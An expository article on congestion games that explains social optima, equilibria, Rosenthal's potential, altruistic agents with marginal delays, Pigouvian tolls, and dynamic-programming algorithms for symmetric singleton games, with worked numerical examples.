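# Computing the social optimum and computing equilibria in congestion games

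## The two problems: least total delay and a stable state

A congestion game is a game-theoretic model of agents that share resources such as roads, machines or network links. Each agent chooses which resources to use, and the delay on a resource depends only on how many agents have chosen it. The American economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the model in 1973 to describe drivers choosing routes through a road network and firms choosing among production processes that use the same inputs. Computer scientists have since applied it to internet routing, processor scheduling and network design.

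The social optimum of a congestion game is the assignment of agents to resources with the least total delay, which a central planner would impose. An equilibrium is an assignment in which no agent can shorten its own delay by switching alone, and agents left to themselves eventually reach one. The two often differ, and which is easier to compute depends on the game.

Most of the research has been on equilibria. Meyers and Schulz (2008), in *The Complexity of Welfare Maximization in Congestion Games*, classified how hard it is to find the optimum in many kinds of game, but Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Optimizing Atomic Congestion*, still described the problem as "severely understudied".

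### The model

A congestion game has n agents and a finite set of resources. Each agent picks one strategy from its own collection, where a strategy is a set of resources, such as the road segments that make up a route. A state is a choice of one strategy for every agent. The load n_e of a resource e is the number of agents using it in a given state. Each of those agents incurs a delay d_e(n_e), which depends only on how many agents use the resource, not on which ones. An agent's own delay is the sum of the delays on all the resources in its strategy.

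The social cost of a state is the sum of all the agents' delays. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, write it in two equivalent ways, adding up agent by agent or resource by resource:

c(S) = Σ over agents i of Σ over e in S_i of d_e(n_e) = Σ over resources e of n_e · d_e(n_e)

Here S is the state and S_i is agent i's strategy in S. The resource-by-resource form is more useful for computation because it doesn't depend on which agents use each resource. Two states with the same loads have the same social cost, even if they distribute the delay differently among the agents. A social optimum is a state with the least social cost.

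An equilibrium, in full a pure Nash equilibrium, is a state in which no agent can lower its own delay by changing only its own strategy. Two details of this definition matter for the arithmetic below. An agent that would merely break even by moving has no reason to move, so ties count as stable. And the definition covers only solitary moves: a state can be an equilibrium even if two agents would both gain by moving together. (In a mixed equilibrium, agents choose among their strategies at random, with probabilities that no agent can improve on for itself. "Equilibrium" without an adjective means the pure kind.)

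Three classes of game come up constantly, and they overlap.

In a symmetric game, all agents have the same set of strategies. For example, commuters who live in the same suburb and work in the same business district play a symmetric game, since any route open to one of them is open to all.

In a singleton game, every strategy is a single resource. Ieong, McGrew and colleagues (2005), in *Fast and Compact*, give the example of factories in a region that each choose one supplier for some input. They let every agent choose any resource, which also makes their games symmetric, but a singleton game can instead restrict each agent to its own set of resources.

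In a network game, the resources are the links of a network, and an agent's strategies are the paths from its starting point to its destination. The game is symmetric if all agents share the same starting point and destination, which is not the case for drivers commuting between different homes and workplaces.

Delay on a road rises with traffic, and much of the literature assumes that delay never falls as the load grows. In other settings, a higher load can lower costs. Brand and colleagues give the example of a logistics network, where sending a hundred parcels together costs less per parcel than sending one. In the factory example, a supplier's price may fall with the volume of orders because of economies of scale, then rise once diseconomies set in.

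### Rosenthal's potential

It is not obvious that an equilibrium should exist at all. One agent's improvement can spoil the position of several others, whose responses may disturb the first agent again, and nothing so far rules out that they chase each other around forever. Rosenthal ruled it out with a single function of the state. For each resource, add up its delays at every load from 1 to the current one, then sum over the resources:

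Φ(S) = Σ over resources e of [ d_e(1) + d_e(2) + … + d_e(n_e) ]

This is the potential, which resembles the social cost but differs from it. A road with delay x, where x is its number of users, contributes 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 to the social cost and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the potential when it has three users. The potential counts delays as if the users had arrived one after another and each had kept the delay it met on arrival.

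The useful property of Φ is that whenever one agent changes strategy and the rest stay put, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own delay. The proof only needs a look at each resource in turn:

- A resource that belongs to both the old and the new strategy keeps its load, so its part of Φ stays the same, and so does what the agent pays there.
- A resource e that the agent leaves drops from load n_e to n_e − 1. Its sum loses the last term, d_e(n_e), which is what the agent was paying there.
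- A resource f that the agent joins rises from load n_f to n_f + 1. Its sum gains the term d_f(n_f + 1), which is what the agent now pays there.

When an agent moves, the total change in Φ is its new delay minus its old one. The move also changes the delays of other agents who share the resources it left or joined, but Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues observe in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* that Φ tracks only the change in the moving agent's delay.

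A congestion game has finitely many states, so at least one of them minimizes the potential Φ. No agent can reduce its own delay by moving from that state, because the move would lower Φ further, so the state is an equilibrium. Any sequence of improving moves must also end at an equilibrium, because each move strictly lowers Φ and so no state can repeat. Both results hold for any delay functions, whether or not delays increase with congestion.

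As *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) sets out, the equilibria are the local optima of the potential, the states where no single agent can lower it by moving, and the state of least potential is one of them. The argument guarantees that a sequence of improving moves ends, but the sequence may be very long because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

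### Four agents and two roads

Four drivers must all get from one place to another by Road A or Road B. Road A is short but narrow, and if x drivers take it, each needs x minutes. Road B is long and wide, and takes 4 minutes regardless of traffic. The game is both symmetric and singleton. Because the drivers are interchangeable, there are only five cases, with zero to four drivers on Road A.

| On A | On B | Social cost | Potential | Can a driver gain by switching alone? |
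| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 | Yes, from B to A (4 minutes down to 1) |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 13 | Yes, from B to A (4 down to 2) |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 11 | Yes, from B to A (4 down to 3) |
| 3 | 1 | 13 | 10 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 10 | No |

The optimum puts two drivers on each road, for a social cost of 2·2 + 2·4 = 12. It is not stable, because either driver on B can switch to A and arrive in 3 minutes instead of 4. The switch lowers the potential by 1, from 11 to 10, but raises the social cost by 1, because it removes 4 minutes of delay from B and adds 5 to A. Those 5 minutes are the third driver's marginal delay on A, made up of the driver's own 3 minutes and 1 extra minute for each of the two drivers already there.

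Drivers stop switching once three are on A. The driver on B would also take 4 minutes on A, so would gain nothing by switching, and the drivers on A would take longer on B. This state is an equilibrium with a total delay of 13 minutes. Having all four drivers on A is also an equilibrium, because each takes 4 minutes and would take 4 minutes on B, but the total delay is 16 minutes. Both equilibria have the minimum potential, 10, so minimising the potential is not enough to find the one with less total delay.

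In this example, drivers who start anywhere else and move one at a time, only when they strictly gain, end up in the equilibrium with the lower total delay, but this isn't guaranteed in general. Ieong and colleagues report games in which agents who take turns choosing their best response always end up with total delay far above the optimum, unless they start in an equilibrium with low total delay.

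Two ratios measure how much worse equilibria are than the optimum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed the price of anarchy, which is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the optimum. On the two roads it is 16/12, or 4/3. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, and is 13/12. Anshelevich and colleagues explain that the best equilibrium matters because, in many networks, a protocol proposes a solution and each agent can accept it or defect. The best equilibrium is then the proposal with the lowest social cost from which no agent will defect, and the price of stability measures the loss that remains even when a well-meaning designer makes the proposal.

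The gap between the two ratios shrinks as the number of drivers grows. Let there be n drivers, with n even, and let road B take n minutes. The optimum still splits the drivers equally, with a social cost of 3n²/4. The equilibria have n − 1 or n drivers on A, with social costs of n² − n + 1 and n² respectively. The price of anarchy is 4/3 for every n, while the price of stability rises towards 4/3, from about 1.08 with four drivers to 1.32 with a hundred. In the limit of continuous traffic, where each driver is a negligible part of the flow, all the equilibria of a game have the same social cost. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (2026) starts from this well-known fact. With indivisible agents, equilibria can differ in social cost, so "find an equilibrium" becomes an ambiguous request.

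### Four questions about one game

Given the description of a game, one can ask for any of the following:

- a social optimum, whether or not it is stable;
- an equilibrium, no matter which;
- the best equilibrium, the one with the least social cost;
- a decision on whether the game has an equilibrium at all.

In the two-road example, the answers are, in order, two drivers on each road, three or four on A, three on A, and yes. Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that every ordinary congestion game has a stable state, but one may not exist when the model changes. Hoefer and Skopalik construct a game with two resources, three ordinary selfish agents and one altruist (an agent that minimises the social cost instead of its own delay) in which some agent always has a reason to move. Stable states can also fail to exist in weighted games, where a truck, for example, adds more load than a car.

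The other three questions can differ sharply in difficulty even on the same game. Meyers and Schulz point to network games in which all players share one origin and destination and delays never fall with load. In these games, an equilibrium is easy to find but the optimum is hard. Anshelevich and colleagues study games in which agents split the cost of the links they use. Such a game always has an equilibrium, but they prove that it is hard to tell whether it has one below a given cost.

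A problem is "easy" here if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Trying every state takes far longer than that, since a hundred drivers on two roads already have 2^100 states, about 10^30. A problem is "hard", or NP-hard, if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it since the question, known as P versus NP, came up in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, but P versus NP itself remains open. Results that rule out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard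 problems therefore carry the condition "unless P = NP".

Listing every strategy can make the input very large. The delays take only one number for each resource and each possible load, but with k resources an agent may have up to 2^k strategies. Singleton games avoid this problem, and so do network games, because an origin and a destination on a map specify all the paths between them. A chain of thirty stages with two parallel roads at each stage has only sixty roads but more than a billion routes. An efficient algorithm for network games therefore has to work from the map without listing the routes.

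When an optimum is too hard to compute exactly, an approximation algorithm can still guarantee a state of bounded cost. An algorithm has approximation factor α if it runs in polynomial time and always returns a state costing at most α times the optimum. As Meyers and Schulz remark, a polynomial-time algorithm that finds equilibria is an approximation algorithm whose factor is at most the price of anarchy. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) proves that it is NP-hard to approximate the least social cost within any factor smaller than an explicit bound, which depends only on the kind of delays allowed. For some classes of game, no finite factor is possible unless P = NP. This happens when it is NP-hard to tell whether the optimum costs zero, because any multiple of zero is zero, so an algorithm with a finite factor would have to return a zero-cost state whenever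 one exists.

NP-hardness is a poor measure of how hard it is to find an arbitrary equilibrium, because one always exists. Complexity theorists instead compare this task with classes of local search problems, as Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) do for mixed equilibria in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*.

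## Treating every agent as an altruist

A simple change to the agents' goals turns the search for a social optimum into a search for an equilibrium. Suppose every agent is an altruist and switches strategy only when the switch lowers the total delay of all agents, including its own. The optimum is then an equilibrium, because no switch can lower a total that is already at its minimum. The altruists also play an ordinary congestion game, with the same agents, resources and strategies but different delays, so everything known about equilibria in congestion games applies to them.

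### Marginal delay

Take a resource with delay d and load x. Its users together pay x·d(x). If one of them leaves, the rest pay (x − 1)·d(x − 1). The difference is the marginal delay, the amount that the x-th user adds to the social cost:

d'(x) = x·d(x) − (x − 1)·d(x − 1)

The same quantity splits into two parts:

d'(x) = d(x) + (x − 1)·[d(x) − d(x − 1)]

The first part is the user's own delay, which is the only part an egoist considers. The second is the extra delay the user causes the other x − 1 users.

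When an altruist switches strategies, the social cost falls by d'_e(n_e) on each resource e that it leaves and rises by d'_f(n_f + 1) on each resource f that it joins. Resources that belong to both strategies keep their loads, so they don't change the social cost. The altruist therefore switches exactly when the marginal delays on the resources it would join add up to less than those on the resources it would leave. An egoist in a game with delays d' in place of d would make the same choice. Hoefer and Skopalik prove this equivalence and use it to treat altruists as selfish agents with modified delays.

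The equivalence depends on each altruist giving its own delay the same weight as anyone else's. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) also covers agents that care only about the delay of others. With such agents, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

### The potential becomes the social cost

Since the altruists' game is a congestion game, it has a Rosenthal potential, which adds up the marginal delays on each resource from load 1 to the current load. For a resource with load n the sum is

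d'(1) + d'(2) + … + d'(n) = [1·d(1) − 0] + [2·d(2) − 1·d(1)] + … + [n·d(n) − (n − 1)·d(n − 1)] = n·d(n)

Every term except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to n·d(n). Adding this up over all resources gives the social cost of the original game. *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (Del Pia, Ferris and Michini, 2018) uses this identity to compute optima in symmetric network games and some related classes.

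A state that minimizes the potential is always an equilibrium. In the altruists' game, these are the states that minimize social cost, so every social optimum is an altruist equilibrium. The best altruist equilibrium is therefore a social optimum, and the price of stability among altruists is 1 for any delays and any strategy sets.

In the example of four drivers and two roads, the delays and marginal delays are as follows.

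| Load | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay on A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Marginal delay on A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Delay on B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Marginal delay on B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each driver added to a road increases the social cost by that road's next marginal delay. The four smallest of the eight marginal delays are 1, 3, 4 and 4, which sum to 12 and put two drivers on each road, the optimum from the earlier table. This assignment is also stable for altruists, because a driver who moved from B to A would raise their marginal delay from 4 to 5. Having three drivers on A was an equilibrium for egoists, but it is not stable for altruists, because any of the three could lower their marginal delay from 5 to 4 by moving to B.

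"Best" must mean lowest social cost in the original game. At the optimum, the two drivers on A each face a marginal delay of 3 and the two on B each face 4, for a total of 14, while the true total delay is 12. The sum of marginal delays counts twice the delay that drivers cause one another, so ranking equilibria by it could pick the wrong one.

### Altruists can get stuck

An altruist equilibrium is a state in which no single agent can lower the social cost by switching strategies, though several switches together might. Hoefer and Skopalik give two small games with altruist equilibria that do not minimize the social cost.

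In the first example, three agents choose between two resources. Resource 1 has a delay of 16 with one user, 32 with two and 36 with three. Resource 2 has a delay of 45 however many agents use it.

| On resource 1 | On resource 2 | Social cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 108 |
| 2 | 1 | 109 |
| 1 | 2 | 106 |
| 0 | 3 | 135 |

With all three agents on resource 1, the social cost is 108. If one altruist moved to the other resource, the social cost would rise to 109, so all three stay, even though a second move would then lower it to 106. The marginal delays on resource 1 are 16, 48 and 44, so the third user adds less to the social cost than the second. The first move would therefore remove 44 from resource 1 and add 45 to the other resource, while the second would remove 48 and also add 45.

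Because of the dip, picking the smallest marginal delays also fails. The three smallest here are 16, 44 and 45, which sum to 105. No assignment achieves a total that low, because resource 1 can't have a third user without a second.

If the altruists start with two agents on resource 1 and one on resource 2, the result depends on who moves first. The group reaches the optimum if an agent leaves resource 1, and the inferior equilibrium if the third agent joins it. Either move lowers the social cost. Egoists in the same game have only the inferior equilibrium, with a cost of 108, because an agent on resource 2 can always shorten its own delay by switching.

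The second game has well-behaved delays but restricts the agents' choices. Resources 1 and 2 have delay 8x, and resource 3 has delay 4x. Agent 1 may use resource 1 or 2, and agents 2 and 3 may each use resource 2 or 3. The optimum gives each agent its own resource and costs 8 + 8 + 4 = 20. In another state, agent 1 uses resource 2 and the other two share resource 3. Hoefer and Skopalik print the cost of this state as 32, but their delays give each agent 8, for a total of 24.

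The marginal delays are 8, 24 and 40 on resources 1 and 2, and 4, 12 and 20 on resource 3. Agents 2 and 3 each face 12 and would face 24 on resource 2, so they stay. Agent 1 faces 8 and would face the same on resource 1, so it has no reason to move either. If it did, one of the others would move to the vacated resource 2, and the total delay would drop to 20.

The example relies on a tie, which a considerate agent might break by moving, since the move would not raise the social cost. Changing resource 1's delay to 9x removes the tie. Agent 1's move would then raise the social cost from 24 to 25, so agent 1 strictly prefers to stay. The optimal social cost is only 21, but reaching it requires both agent 1 and one of the other agents to move.

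In larger games the loss can be greater. If all delays have the form ax + b with a and b at least zero, the total delay in the worst altruist equilibrium can be up to three times the optimum, compared with two and a half times for egoists. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) attributes the bound to Caragiannis and colleagues, and explains that the ratio is higher for altruists because one agent's switch can affect many others. An altruist takes that harm into account and so may stay where an egoist would leave.

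### When any altruist equilibrium will do

The first game fails because a marginal delay falls as the load grows. Del Pia and colleagues call a delay weakly convex if this never happens, that is, if

x·d(x) − (x − 1)·d(x − 1) ≤ (x + 1)·d(x + 1) − x·d(x)

at every load x. Meyers and Schulz use the name "convex nondecreasing" for the same condition. By the telescoping sum, d(x) is the average of the first x marginal delays, so if the marginal delays never fall, the delay itself can't fall either.

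The condition is weaker than convexity, which requires each additional user to increase the delay by at least as much as the previous one. A delay of ax + b has marginal delay a(2x − 1) + b, which rises with x if a is positive. A delay of √x grows more slowly as x increases, yet its marginal delays still rise, from 1 to about 1.83 and then 2.37. In the first game, raising the delay at load 3 from 36 to 38 would have satisfied the condition. The marginal delays would then be 16, 48 and 50, and an altruist would leave the crowded resource at once.

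The second game has weakly convex delays, so weak convexity alone doesn't guarantee that every altruist equilibrium is a social optimum. If the game is also symmetric and singleton, every altruist equilibrium is a social optimum, and the price of anarchy among altruists is 1. Hoefer and Skopalik remark that this has an easy proof by an exchange argument, which runs as follows.

Let n_e be the load of each resource e in some altruist equilibrium, and let o_e be its load in some optimum. If the two sets of loads are the same, the costs are the same and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, since both sets add up to the number of agents, at least one resource has more agents in the equilibrium than in the optimum, and at least one has fewer. Let e be any resource of the first sort and f any of the second. An agent on e is free to switch to f. The state is an equilibrium, so the switch would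 not lower the social cost:

d'_e(n_e) ≤ d'_f(n_f + 1)

We can turn the equilibrium into the optimum by moving agents one at a time from resources with more agents than in the optimum to resources with fewer. Removing an agent from e reduces the total delay by the marginal delay at load n_e or below, which is at most d'_e(n_e) by weak convexity. Adding an agent to f increases the total delay by the marginal delay at load n_f + 1 or above, which is at least d'_f(n_f + 1). So every addition increases the total delay by at least as much as any removal reduces it. There are as many additions as removals, so the optimum can't have a lower total delay than the equilibrium.

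In the first game, the argument fails at the step from one removal to the next, because removing the second agent from resource 1 saves more than removing the first. In the second game, it fails earlier, at the inequality between resources 3 and 1. Resource 3 has one agent too many and resource 1 has one too few, but the inequality need not hold because no agent on resource 3 may use resource 1.

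The argument also relies on strategies being single resources. Consider two agents with the same four strategies: {a, b}, {c, d}, {a, c, q} and {b, d, q}. Resources a, b, c and d have delay x, and q has a constant delay of 1. If one agent plays {a, c, q} and the other {b, d, q}, the social cost is 6. An agent that switched to {a, b} or {c, d} would avoid the delay on q but share a resource with the other agent, raising the social cost to 7. Copying the other agent's strategy would raise it to 10. The state is therefore stable, even though the social cost would be 4 with one agent on {a, b} and the other on {c, d}. The game is symmetric and all its delays are weakly convex, but an agent can't exchange one resource in its strategy without changing others.

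Chen and colleagues cite a bound for symmetric singleton games with linear delays that shows the price of anarchy shrinking as altruism grows. If every agent has altruism level α, the total delay in the worst equilibrium is at most 4/(3 + α) times the optimum. The bound is 4/3 for egoists, the same ratio as in the two-road example, and 1 for full altruists, which agrees with the exchange argument.

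### The same idea in continuous traffic

Economists knew a version of this step, for continuous traffic, long before Rosenthal defined congestion games. If x is now the amount of traffic on a road and d(x) its delay, the marginal cost of a little more traffic is the derivative of x·d(x), which is

d(x) + x·(rate at which d rises at x)

As with whole agents, the first term is the newcomer's own delay and the second is the extra delay for the traffic already there. Roughgarden and Tardos call the second term "conscientious" in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) because an optimal flow accounts for it, while selfish traffic ignores it.

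The idea is usually traced to the economist Arthur Pigou, who described two roads between the same two places in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Carts would spread across the roads until both were equally troublesome to use. Moving a few carts off the more congested road might greatly help the drivers who stayed and only slightly hurt those on the other road, so a well-chosen tax on the congested road would improve matters.

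*Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much. He later gave the claim up. The American economist Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the good road would charge the right toll without any tax. The two-road example with four units of continuous traffic shows why. If x units use road A, their delay is x minutes, against 4 on road B, so the owner can charge each of them the equivalent of 4 − x minutes. Revenue is x(4 − x), which is greatest at x = 2, the same number as in the optimal split. The toll of 2 equals the conscientious term. Pigou dropped the roads from later editions, and transport economists revived them only in the 1950s.

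Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, extended the analysis from two roads to networks with many origins and destinations. They found that an efficient network needs a toll on every congested link. McDonald quotes their rule that the toll should equal the increase in the average user's cost from a unit of extra traffic, multiplied by the total flow, which is again the conscientious term. They also wrote the equilibrium as the solution of an optimisation problem. Boyce and Nagurney recount in *In Memoriam* that the conditions for a solution of that problem correspond to traffic following the shortest routes.

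Roughgarden and Tardos write both the equilibrium and the optimum as minimisation problems over all ways of routing the traffic. The equilibrium minimises the sum over roads of the area under the delay curve from 0 to the current flow, which is the continuous counterpart of Rosenthal's potential. The optimum minimises the sum of x·d(x). If delays never fall as flow rises and x·d(x) is convex on every road, both problems are convex programs, meaning that they minimise a bowl-shaped function over a set without gaps or dents. In a convex program, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, so a flow is optimal if and only if it is an equilibrium for the marginal costs. Roughgarden and Tardos credit this result to Beckmann and colleagues and to later work by Dafermos and Sparrow.

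With whole agents, an optimum is still always an altruist equilibrium, but the converse can fail. The second of the two stuck games shows the effect of indivisibility. Replace each agent with one unit of continuous traffic under the same restrictions and begin from the same state. Resource 1 is empty, so its marginal cost is 0, while the marginal cost on resource 2 is 16. Some of the first unit moves from resource 2 to resource 1 at once, which makes room on resource 2 for traffic from resource 3. The flow settles at 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5 units on the three resources, where all marginal costs equal 12 and the total delay is 18. No tie or barrier stops it earlier, because small amounts of traffic can move separately.

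Charging continuous traffic for the second term therefore produces the optimum in any network if all users trade time for money at the same rate. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) calls such charges an attempt to induce "artificial altruism". With indivisible agents, the charges make the optimum stable, but *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) finds that they lead to a worse price of anarchy than no charge.

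### When the translation gives an algorithm

Treating agents as altruists restates the problem of finding a social optimum without making it easier. The best altruist equilibrium is a social optimum, so the two are equally hard to find. For network games with one shared origin and destination, Meyers and Schulz show that the optimum is easy to compute when delays are weakly convex but hard in general. The marginal delays are equally simple to write down with or without this convexity.

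Letting altruists play the game is not always a substitute for computing the social optimum. If they move one at a time, they will reach an equilibrium, but it may be worse than the optimum. Every agent must also be an altruist, because a mixed population may have no equilibrium.

The restatement helps when an existing method for finding equilibria still works with the marginal delays. For symmetric singleton games, Hoefer and Skopalik's algorithm uses dynamic programming to find the best equilibrium for any delays. When every agent is an altruist, it returns a social optimum in polynomial time, even if marginal delays sometimes fall, as in the first stuck game. Del Pia and colleagues take an algorithm that finds a state of least potential when delays never fall, and run it on the marginal delays. They need weak convexity for this, because it is equivalent to the marginal delays never falling.

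The translation also works in reverse. Any list of delays g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on is the list of marginal delays of another delay function, the running average

d(x) = [g(1) + g(2) + … + g(x)] / x

Road A's delays of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for instance, are the marginal delays of a road with delays 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Minimising the potential of one game is thus the same problem as minimising the social cost of another with the same agents and strategies. The first game's delays are non-decreasing if and only if the second game's are weakly convex. Finding an optimum and finding an equilibrium can therefore differ in difficulty only because some delays aren't weakly convex, or because egoists can settle in an equilibrium that doesn't minimise the potential.

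## Parallel resources open to everyone: dynamic programming

In a symmetric singleton game, every agent may choose any one resource. Polynomial-time algorithms find both the best equilibrium and the social optimum of such a game, even if delays rise and fall arbitrarily with the load. Ieong and colleagues gave the algorithm for the best equilibrium, and Hoefer and Skopalik obtained the optimum as a by-product of extending it. Computing the optimum directly is much simpler than either algorithm.

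Because the agents are interchangeable, only the loads matter. There are still too many combinations of loads to try them all, since 100 agents can spread over 20 resources in about 5 × 10^21 ways. Searching only the equilibria doesn't help, because there can be exponentially many of those too. Ieong and colleagues give an example in which each resource has zero delay at even loads and infinite delay at odd ones, so every way of placing the agents in pairs is an equilibrium.

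Both algorithms use dynamic programming. They solve versions of the problem with fewer resources and fewer agents, store the answers in a table and use them to solve larger versions.

### Merging two equilibria

Suppose the resources fall into two separate groups, and the agents in each group are in equilibrium as long as they can't leave it. The combined state may still be unstable, because an agent might gain by crossing to the other group. Ieong and colleagues check for this with two numbers per group:

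- The maximum exposed cost M is the highest delay that any agent in the group now pays.
- The minimum vacant cost V is the lowest delay that one more agent would pay on any resource in the group.

The combined state is an equilibrium exactly when M₁ ≤ V₂ and M₂ ≤ V₁. An agent in group 1 has cost at most M₁ and would have cost at least V₂ after crossing, so it has no reason to cross if M₁ ≤ V₂. If M₁ > V₂, the agent with cost M₁ gains by moving to the resource where its cost would be V₂. The same argument applies to group 2 with the second inequality.

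In the example of four drivers and two roads, each road is its own group. With two drivers on each road, M = 4 on road B exceeds V = 3 on road A, so the merger fails. With three drivers on A and one on B, road A has M = 3 and V = 4, and road B has M = V = 4. Both inequalities hold, so the state is an equilibrium.

### The table for the best equilibrium

The algorithm adds resources one at a time. Let A(h, B, M, V) be the lowest social cost of any equilibrium of B agents on the first h resources in which the maximum exposed cost is at most M and the minimum vacant cost is at least V. If no such equilibrium exists, this value is infinite.

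The dynamic program can keep only the lowest-cost equilibrium for each combination. Suppose the best equilibrium of the whole game used a higher-cost arrangement on the first h resources. The lowest-cost arrangement has the same number of agents and respects the same two limits, so swapping it in would give no agent a reason to move between the first h resources and the rest. The result would be an equilibrium with a lower social cost than the best one, which is a contradiction.

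To fill an entry, the algorithm tries every way of dividing the B agents between resource h and the earlier resources, with every pair of limits m and v for the earlier resources. It accepts a combination only if the two parts can merge. When it has added all the resources, the entry for n agents with the loosest limits is the social cost of the best equilibrium. Recording the choice that produced each entry lets the algorithm recover the loads.

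With n agents and k resources, there are at most nk different delay values, so M and V each have at most nk possible values. The table therefore has on the order of n³k³ entries. Filling each entry requires trying up to n divisions of the agents and up to nk values for each of m and v, or n³k² combinations. Multiplying the two gives the O(n⁶k⁵) running time that Ieong and colleagues state.

The search over m and v is avoidable. Once a agents are on resource h, the earlier resources only have to keep their exposed cost at or below both M and d_h(a + 1), and their vacant cost at or above both V and d_h(a). The loosest limits that satisfy these conditions give the lowest cost, so

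A(h, B, M, V) = min over a of [ a·d_h(a) + A(h − 1, B − a, min{M, d_h(a + 1)}, max{V, d_h(a)}) ]

where a ranges over the loads with d_h(a) ≤ M and d_h(a + 1) ≥ V. (An empty resource counts as having an exposed cost of minus infinity, and a load above n as having infinite delay.) Each entry now takes at most n + 1 trials, which reduces the running time to O(n⁴k³). For 100 agents and 20 resources, n⁶k⁵ is about 3 × 10^18 and n⁴k³ is 8 × 10^11.

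### Other criteria for choosing an equilibrium

The algorithm can use the same table to find the equilibrium that minimizes the maximum delay of any agent. In that case, it combines two parts by taking the larger of their maximum delays instead of adding their social costs.

Other criteria are much harder. Ieong and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the cheapest equilibrium among those that cost at least a given amount. They motivate this criterion with the example of a contractor who has a fixed budget and whose coders switch freely between projects. However, a budget normally sets a maximum on spending, while this criterion sets a minimum.

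They only sketch their proof, which starts from the Partition problem: given whole numbers with sum 2S, decide whether some of them add up to exactly S. One construction that works has a resource for each of the r numbers, one spare resource and 2r agents. When exactly two agents use the resource for the number a, each has a delay of a/2. The spare resource has zero delay when its load is even. Any other positive load on any resource gives a delay greater than 2S.

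Suppose agents occupy the number resources only in pairs and the rest use the spare resource. Any agent that moved alone would create an odd load and incur the prohibitive delay, so every such state is an equilibrium. Its social cost is the sum of the numbers whose resources are in use. All other states have a social cost of more than 2S. Therefore, the minimum social cost among equilibria with social cost at least S is exactly S if and only if the Partition problem has a solution.

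The table fails here because it keeps only the arrangement with the least delay for each part, and an arrangement with more delay may be needed to bring the total up to the floor. If the delays are small whole numbers, the table can also keep a separate entry for every possible total. In a Partition problem, the numbers may have many digits, and then there are too many totals to list.

### Egoists and altruists together

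Hoefer and Skopalik extend the method to games in which some agents are egoists and the others altruists. Such a game may have no equilibrium, so their algorithm first decides whether one exists.

The algorithm uses a pair of thresholds for each kind of agent. For egoists, these are the highest delay that any egoist experiences and the lowest delay that one more agent would face. For altruists, they are the same quantities computed from marginal delays. Each of the four thresholds has at most nk possible values, so there are at most n⁴k⁴ combinations, and the algorithm runs once for each.

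In each run, the algorithm keeps a table of how many agents remain to be placed, with rows for egoists and columns for altruists. At the start, it marks only the entry where all agents remain as reachable. For each new resource, it tries every combination of egoist and altruist numbers that respects the thresholds, subtracts these numbers from each reachable entry, and marks the resulting entries as reachable. If the entry where no agents remain is reachable after the last resource, the game has an equilibrium.

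To find the best equilibrium, instead of just marking each entry, the algorithm stores in it the lowest social cost of the agents already placed. Storing the highest cost gives the worst equilibrium.

In their game without an equilibrium, three egoists and one altruist share two identical resources. The delays are 4, 8, 9 and 11 at loads 1 to 4, so the marginal delays are 4, 12, 11 and 17. Some agent gains by moving in every state:

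- With all four agents on one resource, an egoist can cut its delay from 11 to 4 by leaving.
- With three on one resource and one on the other, at least one of the three is an egoist, and it can cut its delay from 9 to 8.
- With two on each, the altruist can lower its marginal delay from 12 to 11, which reduces the social cost from 32 to 31.

The stability test in Hoefer and Skopalik needs a small correction. It requires the highest delay that any agent now incurs to be no greater than the lowest delay that an agent would incur by joining any resource, including the one it already uses. Including that resource is harmless if delays never fall as load increases, but marginal delays can fall even when delays do not.

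In one counterexample, three altruists share two resources, one with delays 1, 3 and 3 and the other with delays 2, 4 and 6. The marginal delays are 1, 5 and 3 on the first and 2, 6 and 10 on the second. The optimum puts two agents on the first resource and one on the second, for a social cost of 8, and no altruist wants to move. The printed test rejects this equilibrium because it compares the marginal delay of 5 for an agent on the first resource with the marginal delay of 3 for a third user there. It also rejects the other three combinations of loads, so the algorithm would report that the game has no equilibrium. Comparing marginal delays only between different resources, as in the merging rule of Ieong and colleagues, corrects the error and keeps the running time polynomial.

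The method also handles partly altruistic agents, as long as the number of altruism levels is constant. An agent with altruism level β behaves like an egoist whose delay is (1 − β)·d + β·d', so each level needs its own pair of thresholds and its own dimension in the table. With L levels, there are up to (nk)^(2L) combinations of thresholds, which is polynomial for any fixed L but exponential if every agent has its own level.

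### The plain table for the optimum

Hoefer and Skopalik compute the social optimum by running their algorithm with altruists only. The stability tests exclude unstable states with low social cost, but when every player is an altruist, the state with the lowest social cost is always stable. The tests are therefore unnecessary, as are the thresholds in the table and the repair.

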